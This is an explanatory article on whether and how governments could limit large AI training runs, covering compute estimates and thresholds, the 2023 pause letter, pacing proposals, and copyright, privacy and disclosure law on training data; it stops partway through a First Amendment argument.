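# Legal limits on large-scale AI training, company self-governance, and the proposed alternatives

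## Large-scale training and what it would mean to limit it by law

Large-scale AI training is how companies build the most capable AI models, using very large datasets and amounts of computing power. Some researchers and campaigners think it could end in catastrophe and want governments to slow or stop it. No government had capped it by late 2026. Most of the restraint on frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, comes from self-governance, meaning limits and checks they adopt that the law does not require.

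### What a training run is

A modern AI model is a neural network, which is made up of simple connected calculating units. Adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, set how strongly each unit affects the next. During training, developers feed the network data, and an algorithm measures its mistakes and adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have made those mistakes smaller. A training run is this whole process, from start to finished model.

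Large-scale training usually begins with pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from a huge and varied collection of text, images or sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

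Post-training then makes this broad but unpolished "base model" useful. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples, such as radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and developers reward good outputs, using human ratings or, in areas such as mathematics and programming, answers that a computer can check. Both methods change the model's parameters, so both are part of the training run.

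Inference is the use of a finished model to get outputs, such as when someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip. It does not change the model's parameters. So-called reasoning systems do a lot of their work at this stage, writing out long intermediate steps before they answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing during inference. A law that limited only pre-training would therefore not cover a growing part of what makes models more capable.

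### From dataset size to compute

The usual measure of a training run is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in it. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication, roughly speaking. For an ordinary language model there is a handy approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one.

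The 6 comes from a count in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). In the forward pass, the model processes a token by multiplying each parameter by an input and adding the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. The backward pass then works out how each parameter should change. It takes about twice as many operations, which adds four and brings the total to six per parameter for each token.

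Take a model with 70 billion parameters and a training set of 15 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act give a second method, which makes such numbers easier to picture. It multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. The Commission's example assumes that an H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and runs at 50% utilisation. On those figures, the 70-billion-parameter model needs about 3.5 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for about 15 days.

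Training compute depends on the number of parameters as well as the size of the dataset. Doubling the tokens doubles the compute, unless the developer also halves the number of parameters. Training a model with 35 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens again takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The ratio of tokens to parameters varies a lot in practice. Among the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters took more compute (1.3 × 10^23 FLOP) than one with 3.8 billion (7.5 × 10^22), because its developer used about eleven times as many tokens.

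The formula suits "dense" models, in which every parameter is used for every token. For models that use only some of their parameters for a given token, N is the number of active parameters. Reinforcement learning also takes more computation per token, because the model must first generate its own attempts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass for generating the attempts, another for comparing them with a reference model, and then the standard training computation, for a total of roughly 10N operations per generated token.

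Lawmakers like training compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before the run begins, when there is no model yet to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), written for the EU's Joint Research Centre, sets out this reason. A law can therefore set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a duty or ban applies. Such a threshold is weakened by algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that lower the compute needed to reach a given capability.

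### Why limit training as well as use

In this debate, catastrophic risk means the risk of mass death, very large economic damage or lasting loss of human control over AI. The "systemic risk" of EU law is broader. In the wording quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss, it also includes negative effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged in February 2026 that existing systems could not yet escape human control, though they were improving in relevant skills. Misuse is a more immediate risk. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

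Most safety law applies when somebody sells or uses a product, but there are arguments for regulating AI earlier, while it is being developed. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in TIME in March 2023 that the critical thresholds on the way to smarter-than-human AI may not be obvious, and that a laboratory could conceivably cross one during its research. In that case, the danger would arise before there was any product to regulate. In *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, compared AI research with virology. He said that governments heavily regulate research that makes viruses more dangerous, without waiting for someone to sell the virus.

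A less speculative argument for limiting training itself is that a rule that applies only at public release may come too late. A trained model is a file, so once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them, and users can strip out the safeguards. Companies also run models internally, where outsiders see little of what happens.

Training is still the wrong target for some harms. A model does no harm until someone runs it, and biased hiring software is a problem of use that a regulator can correct case by case. The argument for regulating training is much stronger for loss of control, and for models that might leak or that a developer plans to publish.

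*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) uses the same distinction to argue against legal limits. Steven Koonin, a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former US under secretary for science, separates the domestic use of AI, in fields such as lending, medical diagnosis and policing, from the development of increasingly capable systems through frontier research and large-scale training. He argues that regulating use is feasible and already under way, but that development is harder to regulate because it goes on in dozens of countries, the methods are in the open literature, anyone can rent the computing power, and no single jurisdiction can decide what capabilities will exist. In his view, talking about "regulating AI" as one project makes regulating development look easier than it is.

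The distinction is a good one, but it settles less than it seems to. Koonin also wants frontier developers in the United States to keep records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to open them to a government body, which is also a way of regulating development. Koonin's doubt is about restraint, especially worldwide restraint.

### Six kinds of rule

People on all sides of the debate use words like "pause" and "regulation" loosely. An invented example helps to make their meanings precise. Suppose that a company called Northfell has trained a model with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and now plans a run ten times as large. The numerical limits in the table are also invented.

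| Kind of rule | What it would mean for Northfell |
|---|---|
| Moratorium: a legal ban, temporary or open-ended, on training above some level | If the level is that of its existing model, Northfell cannot start the new run until the ban ends. |
| Cap: a standing ceiling on the compute of any one run | With a ceiling of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, Northfell can train a model with nearly five times the compute of its last one, but has to drop the plan for ten times. |
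| Pacing: slower capability gains, without a stop to training | If a developer may at most double its largest run each year, Northfell gets to its planned run in the fourth year. |
| Licensing: permission from a regulator before training or before release | Northfell applies, shows that it meets the safety conditions, and waits for an answer. |
| Transparency duty: an obligation to disclose | Northfell trains at whatever scale it likes, but must publish or report such things as safety plans, test results and incidents. |
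| Self-governance: the company's own rules | Northfell follows its frontier safety framework, a published document on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. It can also rewrite the document. |

The categories overlap. A licence whose conditions no applicant can meet amounts to a moratorium, and a moratorium that applies only far above current practice works like a cap. A transparency duty, however strict, never stops a training run by itself. California's and New York's laws on frontier developers, both in effect since 2026, mainly impose transparency duties, with some safety obligations added.

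### The 2023 pause letter

The best-known attempt to halt large training runs is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It was published in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included all the key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange the pause quickly. Laboratories would use the time to write shared safety protocols, overseen by independent auditors, while other AI research continued. The letter also endorsed a form of pacing that OpenAI had suggested, in which the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast their training compute grows.

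The letter left open what counts as "more powerful than GPT-4." The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) proposed training compute as a proxy and suggested that a pause could apply above some threshold, but named no figure. The letter also did not explain how anyone would verify compliance, as Fortune (2023) noted when the news broke.

Institute staff had written the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. Both signed it, along with Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total passed 30,000 within a year. Some early names were fake, and the institute removed them. Few of the serious signatories seem to have expected a pause. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had signed with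 much hope of a six-month halt; most wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed despite having "disagreed with almost every line". The sample was small and self-selected, but the letter's most prominent backers said similar things. Musk said he hadn't expected anyone to agree to a pause (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*), and Tegmark told Albergotti that the main aim had been to make it respectable to discuss slowing down.

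No company paused after the letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but Gizmodo reported that he was correcting an early draft of the letter, which had claimed the opposite. In May, Google's *Introducing PaLM 2* said the company was already training its next model, Gemini. In July, Musk launched his own AI company, xAI (Fortune, 2023). A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) conceded on the institute's behalf, in *The Pause Letter*, that companies had if anything sped up.

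Governments were more active. Aguirre points to a US executive order on safety testing, a declaration by 28 countries at a British summit and the EU's AI Act. It is hard to say how much the letter influenced any of them. None of the three capped training, and President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025. By September 2023, the Future of Life Institute had widened its requests to include registration of large computing resources and deployment licences that depend on proof of safety. Campaigners have since called for outright bans.

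The episode is better evidence about voluntary pauses than about whether large training runs can be stopped at all. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the matter "a collective action problem", meaning that a company that stops alone falls behind. One standard remedy is a law that binds every competitor, but no government tried the moratorium that the letter proposed as a fallback.

### Five conditions for a legal limit

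*The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, Brookings' response to the letter, contains most of the objections that critics still raise to such a law, and Koonin adds to them. Together, the objections imply five conditions that a legal limit must meet to work. How fully it must meet each one depends on its purpose, because a limit meant to gain a few years can still succeed despite evasion that would defeat a permanent ban.

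1. It must be definable. Lawmakers have to state which training runs fall under the limit without leaving an easy way around it. The Brookings commentary asks which metric would serve, who would do the measuring, and whether the law would also reach techniques that produce powerful AI from smaller runs.

2. It must be detectable. Verification, meaning checks from outside that a developer or state is keeping to the limit, has to be possible. Koonin holds that AI training has no equivalent of enriched uranium for inspectors to look for. Tegmark's answer is that the biggest computing sites draw megawatts of power and are visible from space.

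3. It must be lawful. Some public body needs the authority to impose the limit, and the limit has to survive in court. In 2023 no US agency clearly had that authority, according to the Brookings commentary, which also raises an untested argument that the First Amendment protects the use of data for training.

4. It must be politically possible. Koonin expects doctors, farmers, software developers and others who gain from AI to wear down any long-lasting restraint. Tegmark, on the other side, cites a 2023 poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause.

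5. It must survive competition. A US limit has no force abroad, and Koonin argues that states drop agreements once compliance becomes expensive, all the more so when military power is at stake. Tegmark thinks this overstates the conflict, since the Chinese government has its own reasons to stop a domestic company from building something that it cannot control.

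## Compute thresholds: where a law could draw the line

A legal limit on training has to define which runs it covers, and most lawmakers who have faced this problem have chosen a compute threshold. Other fields also use size thresholds. The Federal Reserve, for example, supervises American banks more closely if they have $250 billion or more in assets, even though a bank doesn't become dangerous at exactly that size.

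*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested in September 2024, explains why compute appeals to lawmakers. It can be estimated early, there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring it, and outsiders may be able to check it because somebody has to operate the data centres where the training happens.

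### The lines so far

The EU has the lower of the two main thresholds. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which places extra obligations on the developer. Compute is the default test, but regulators can also consider factors such as dataset size, benchmark results and whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert them to risky models below the threshold.

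President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, set the US threshold at 10^26 FLOP and required developers training models above it to report to the federal government.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, keeps the same threshold and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a "frontier developer" and, according to the National Law Review, must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic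 risks, which an analysis for the California State Assembly describes as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Under the European Commission's assumptions about chips, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take 10,000 H100s about 23 days, and 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in the same time.

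None of these laws limits training. In California, a company that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model has to publish some documents, so a badly placed threshold means the public loses some information. If a ban used the same threshold, a mistake would either let a dangerous run go ahead or stop a harmless one.

### The argument that a fixed line must fail

The usual objection to compute thresholds goes like this:

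1. A law needs something measurable to stand in for danger.
2. Training compute is the best stand-in available.
3. The link between training compute and danger is getting weaker.
4. Therefore any fixed line will fail.

The premises are mostly true, but whether the conclusion follows depends on what the line is for.

A law meant to stop a training run before it starts needs a measurable threshold, because the developer and the regulator both have to know in advance whether the law permits the run. Courts could deal with harm from AI models without such a threshold, since they already apply standards such as "reasonable care" after the event.

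The California report suggests choosing a threshold to fit the rule's purpose. Lawmakers who want to spare start-ups can exempt companies with few employees, and those who fear that models will help with cyberattacks can test models for that ability. The threshold must also be practical, which depends on how early anyone can determine whether it is met, how hard the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify the result. An earlier AI rule in New York illustrates the need for outside verification. It let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and little visible compliance followed.

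Here is how the main candidates compare.

| Measure | When a developer knows it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, before the run | Better methods get more capability from the same total |
| Training cost in dollars | Roughly, before the run | Hard to compare between developers |
| Pre-training loss | During the run, with forecasts beforehand | Takes no account of reinforcement learning |
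| Capability tests | Once there is a model to test | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| Number of users | After release | Far too late for a limit on training |
| Company revenue or spending | Before the run | Tells a regulator nothing about a particular model |

The one serious attempt to define a threshold in dollars has been SB 1047, a California bill that would have set it at $100 million in training costs. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

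A newer rival is pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. For a test text of T tokens,

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(t)

where p(t) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came at position t, having seen everything before it. A perfect predictor would score zero. Companies often quote perplexity instead, which is e^L. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

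In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures and proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gives Anthropic's own figures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit.

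The advantage of loss over compute is that it measures what the training achieved, so a better pre-training method lowers it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, who thinks it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. But loss misses everything that happens after pre-training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, a reasoning model, but scored 137 against o3's 149. These comparisons are rough, since the index scores came from different test set-ups and the two companies measure loss on different texts. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone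 could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, with its own safety risks.

Compute is still the better legal line, though the case for it is fairly modest. The main reason is that a developer can calculate it in advance from things that leave records.

### How fast a line goes stale

Suppose that a capability takes C₀ FLOP to reach today and that algorithmic progress improves efficiency by a factor of g each year. After t years, the same capability takes

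C(t) = C₀ / g^t

The time for the requirement to fall tenfold, say from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, is then

t = ln 10 / ln g

This takes about 1.3 years if efficiency improves sixfold a year, 2.1 years at threefold, and less than seven months at sixtyfold. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* raises the same worry about SB 53 but uses a much slower rate, a doubling every 16 months. At that rate, the line would last about 4.4 years.

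Published estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls mostly range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year. They differ largely because they measure different things. Estimates based on the compute needed to reach a given pre-training loss count only improvements in pre-training. Those based on a given test score also count better post-training and training on the outputs of stronger models, so they tend to be higher. Estimates also depend on whose progress they track. A developer that copies a known capability can use published methods and other people's models, so it will usually reduce the compute needed faster than the developer that got there first.

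Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small runs and a lot in large ones. In an example with made-up numbers, one change to a model's design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25 FLOP. Researchers who test it on small models would badly underestimate its effect near the legal thresholds.

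The relevant rate for a threshold is how fast the compute needed to copy an existing capability falls, because somebody may reach last year's dangerous capability with a training run below this year's threshold. Lawmakers should therefore probably plan for a rate well above threefold.

Growing budgets have the opposite effect. Orrick points out that as investment continues, more models could cross 10^26 and bring more developers under the law. A fixed threshold can end up covering many more models than lawmakers intended and still leave out some of the most capable ones.

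### Frontier models below 10^26

Kaplan's article also describes the most difficult case for the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the article's remark that many used "considerably less" and reports Anthropic's clarification that the totals include post-training, so the figures aren't low because post-training was left out.

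The effect on coverage depends on the law. In the EU, a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP is still well above the threshold of 10^25, so the presumption of systemic risk still applies. Only a model below that threshold, which is a tenth of the American figure, would avoid the presumption, and regulators could still designate it on other grounds. Anthropic has not said whether any of its 2026 models were that small. Biden's order, had it survived, would not have required a report on a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

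Under California's law, one model above 10^26 is enough to make a company a frontier developer. The word "most" suggests that a few Claude models exceeded that threshold, and a commenter on backslashN's post guesses that these include Mythos and Fable. If any did, Anthropic, whose revenue is far above $500 million, still has to publish its framework. But the law requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so a Claude model below the threshold would not need one, however capable it was. A company that kept every run just under 10^26 would have no duties as a frontier developer.

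Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25. It had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publicly in December that the rules had already failed to cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because they relied on 10^26 alone, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). McCandlish thinks the lower threshold could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. It can't be sure, since laboratories usually keep their training compute secret.

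Lowering the threshold tenfold would bring many of these models back under the law, but the fix would be temporary. At sixfold progress a year, a 10^25 threshold adopted in December 2026 would be as outdated by spring 2028 as the 10^26 threshold was when it was replaced.

### Capability that the count leaves out

California's compute total includes post-training, which makes it less of a loophole. But post-training does increase the capability developers get from each operation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a stronger focus on reinforcement learning.

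Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is harder to count. If the law ignores the compute that went into the stronger model, a developer can train one very large model and then distill it into small, capable models that all fall below the line. If the law counts that compute, a start-up that trains on outputs bought from a large company has to report a number that only the large company knows. Under a ban on large runs, distillation would be a smaller problem, since it mostly spreads capabilities that some model already has.

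Heavier inference adds nothing to training compute at all. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 5% of the time, and a computer can check the answers. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

With 50 attempts, that comes to about 92%, so somebody with enough computing power can get the answer from the same model almost every time. Counting inference towards the threshold wouldn't fix this. For the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, 50 attempts of 10,000 tokens each take about 7 × 10^16 FLOP, roughly a hundred-millionth of its training compute.

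*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that neither the EU's threshold nor Biden's order addresses inference. It suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 training FLOP when a model answers in one pass may need only 10^24 when the model samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. These figures are illustrative, and the real saving will vary a lot between tasks, though it should be largest where answers are easy to check. Software that lets a model use tools and keep a memory can also add capability without any training.

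These changes weaken the link between compute and danger in two ways. Algorithmic progress mostly increases what every developer gets from each operation, as long as good methods spread quickly between companies, and lawmakers can correct for that by lowering the threshold. Distillation and inference make models trained with the same compute differ widely in what they can do, and so would a lasting lead in efficiency of the kind that Anthropic believes it has. Lowering the threshold doesn't fix this second problem, because there will be dangerous models below it and harmless ones above it wherever it is set.

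### Filters, company tests and capability triggers

The California report concludes that compute should not be the only threshold and that, if lawmakers use it at all, it may work best as a cheap first filter for models that deserve closer scrutiny. Ansari largely agrees. A crude filter is acceptable if the threshold is low enough, because it will miss few dangerous models, and giving some harmless ones a second look costs little. The EU's system is already close to this.

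For duties to test or report, I think this answers most of the objection.

Under a cap or a moratorium, the compute threshold itself separates legal runs from illegal ones. A fixed cap would hold back developers who want larger runs, but perhaps not by much. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, estimates that perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress comes from better algorithms, and the rest from larger runs and spending on data. On that estimate, freezing the size of the largest runs would slow progress by at most 20 to 40%, unless it also slowed the search for better algorithms. This is one reason some treaty proposals set their caps far below the size of current runs.

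Some advocates of pacing would instead limit the total computing power a company uses for research, since companies need chips to run the experiments that produce better algorithms. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Under this model, halving research compute while keeping labour the same would cut progress by about 27%. The exponents are uncertain, but Kaplan's figures are consistent with the general point that a single run can use little compute even when the research behind it uses an enormous amount.

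Such a rule needs a definition of research that improves capabilities. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes putting doubtful cases in that category, so that companies gain less by relabelling their work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its computing work in chip-hours and publish the breakdown. In the paper's example, pacing cuts capabilities research from 66% to 20% of the total. A company could not get around this limit with better training methods, but it might do so by misreporting its computing work.

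Thresholds can also apply to companies directly, as California's $500 million revenue test does. The California report warns against ordinary measures of company size, which can miss a small company such as DeepSeek, which built a very influential model. A test based on headcount could also cover a giant firm in another industry that is only trying out AI. Measures specific to AI avoid some of these problems. The text of a proposed ballot measure, the California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists more than $500 million a year in AI research spending among its tests of scale. To be covered, a company would also need to control systems above a capability threshold, which a new state commission would define, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026).

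Capability triggers come closest to what people fear. In one example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, novices attempt a simulated version of the steps in a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without, to measure how much the model raises their success rate. But a model has to exist before anyone can test it. A law could partly address this by requiring tests on the previous model, or on unfinished versions at set points in a training run, before training continues.

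METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the more basic objection that AI capability has no scale on which one extra point always means the same improvement, as one extra degree does for temperature. This is a serious problem for a law that limits the rate of progress, but it matters less for a yes-or-no trigger, such as whether a model can find and exploit a particular class of software flaw unaided.

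Officials can also move a compute line as methods improve. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review its definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. Under the statute, published in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department is to favour definitions that developers can apply early and simply and that outsiders can verify, which closely matches the California report's criteria. But the department can only advise the legislature. A July 2025 draft would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The difference matters because the compute needed for a given capability falls by another factor of six with each year of delay, if that estimate is right.

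A legislature could avoid the delay by writing an automatic yearly cut into the law, but it would have to pick a rate. If it assumed sixfold yearly progress and the true figure was threefold, a threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP would fall to about 4.6 × 10^23 after three years instead of 3.7 × 10^24. It would then be eight times too low and would cover many training runs that nobody had meant to regulate.

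## Rules on training data as a way to limit training

A law could in principle limit the data that goes into a training run instead of the compute. The crudest version would cap the number of training tokens. Northfell, the invented company from earlier, wants a run ten times as large as its last one. If the law held it to the 15 trillion tokens it used before, it could still reach 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP by raising the number of parameters from 70 billion to 700 billion, though this would use its chips less efficiently than increasing parameters and tokens together.

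Existing copyright and privacy laws govern whose material a developer may use for training, and disclosure laws require the developer to describe that material. None of these laws was designed to address catastrophic risk, but they could slow training if they made data scarce or expensive enough.

### Copyright: Bartz and the price of piracy

In the United States, a developer needs permission to copy copyrighted works unless the copying is "fair use", an exception that judges apply case by case. They consider factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. A developer that loses can owe up to $150,000 per work, and the court can also issue an injunction or order infringing copies destroyed. The New York Times, in its 2023 suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, asked the court to order the models destroyed too.

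The first big test was *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by book authors. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported that in June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use but building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. A company could therefore buy a book and train on it.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the money covers 482,460 works at roughly $3,000 each, four times the usual statutory minimum. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. Some authors also wanted the court to delete Anthropic's models or end its use of scanned books, but the judge held that this went beyond the settlement. Anthropic had told the court that it never trained any commercially released model on the pirated datasets,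 so destroying the files would not change those models. The authors gave up only claims about past copying, and can still sue over Anthropic's future conduct or its models' outputs. Several appeals followed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

The $1.5 billion settlement may not be enough to slow Anthropic down. It would pay for several leading models, if each costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but it was only about 12% of the $13 billion in new funding that Anthropic announced in September 2025, the month the settlement became public. It was also less than four months of revenue, which Anthropic then put at more than $5 billion a year on an annualised basis. Anthropic could also pay in instalments running to September 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*. In February 2026 it announced another $30 billion in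 funding.

The sum in *Bartz* was a penalty for how Anthropic got the books. At an assumed $20 each, one lawful copy of every title would have cost less than $10 million, so buying books for training remained cheap after the case.

### The fair-use question is still open

*Bartz* doesn't bind other courts, and because the case settled, no appeals court will review its ruling on training. Two days after that ruling, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but on narrower grounds. He suggested that authors might win with better evidence of "market dilution", in which a flood of AI-generated books reduces sales of human-written ones. Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, points out that the result did not depend on this part of the opinion.

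The main appellate decision so far went against the developer. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, trained a legal search engine on material based on headnotes (short summaries of the legal points in a judgment) from Westlaw, a legal research service. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held for the Third Circuit that this was not fair use, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for much the same purpose. Ross's search engine only returned passages from existing judgments, so the decision may not apply to chatbots, which write new text. Lawyers expect to test this almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

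The biggest pending case combines about a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. Hendrix (2026) explains in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that both sides have asked Stein to decide the fair-use question without a trial. In November, Stein accepted 56 outside briefs. The US Justice Department, whose view does not bind Stein, has sided with the developers. It argued in September that compulsory paid licensing would put American AI companies "at a competitive disadvantage", according to Albanese (2026) in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*.

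This case could cost far more than *Bartz*. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. If every work qualified, damages would total about $8 billion at $750 a work and $32 billion at the *Bartz* rate. A judgment that size could well delay a company's next training run, and an injunction could stop one. But the outcome would depend on who owned the text, so the case would not affect a dangerous model trained on other text.

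### Privacy law can reach the model itself

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, developers need a legal basis for training on personal data. Consent is one, but developers more often rely on "legitimate interests", which means weighing their own reasons against the rights of the people concerned. They must also tell people how they are using the data and handle objections and requests for erasure. Erasure is difficult after training because the model has no separate record for each person that an engineer could delete.

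The EU's national data protection regulators can ban the processing of data, order its erasure and fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings these regulators together, said that they could in some cases order a developer to erase a whole training dataset or the model itself. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete the facial-recognition models it had built from users' photos.

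Regulators and courts have been more lenient with large language models. Italy's regulator restricted ChatGPT in March 2023 and OpenAI blocked Italian users, but it restored the service within about a month, after adding privacy notices and controls. In 2025 a German appeals court refused to stop Meta from training on public posts by adult users.

A deletion order would also be less effective than it seems if the developer could clean the dataset and train again. Northfell's existing run took 3.5 million chip-hours, so repeating it at an assumed $2 per chip-hour would cost $7 million, excluding post-training and the work of finding the offending data. The second model would probably be about as capable as the first.

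### Disclosure

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's template asks for the main datasets and, for text scraped from the web, the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply. It can also ask them to withdraw a model from the European market, but it can't use the summary to set a maximum size for a training run.

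The Act also requires developers to have a policy for following EU copyright law, which lets rights holders opt out of text and data mining. Recital 106, an explanatory passage in the Act, applies this requirement to models sold in the EU regardless of where they were trained. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts this with the American position. Winning on fair use in the US would not settle a developer's obligations in Europe.

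California's law, AB 2013, requires less. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that addresses twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). This summary can help a copyright owner decide whether to sue, but it would help a safety regulator much less because it is hard to tell what a model can do from a list of websites.

### Does the First Amendment protect training?

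Even so modest a law has ended up in court, which bears on an older argument against any limit on training. The Brookings commentary on the pause letter, by John Villasenor, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the case in 2023. Spelled out in full, it needs four premises, of which the commentary states the first two and leaves the others implicit:

1. The First Amendment protects receiving information, including digital information from the internet.
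2. The developer built its dataset without violating copyright law or a contract.
3. Using information to train a model has the same protection as receiving it.
4. The government's reasons for a moratorium are too weak to override that protection.

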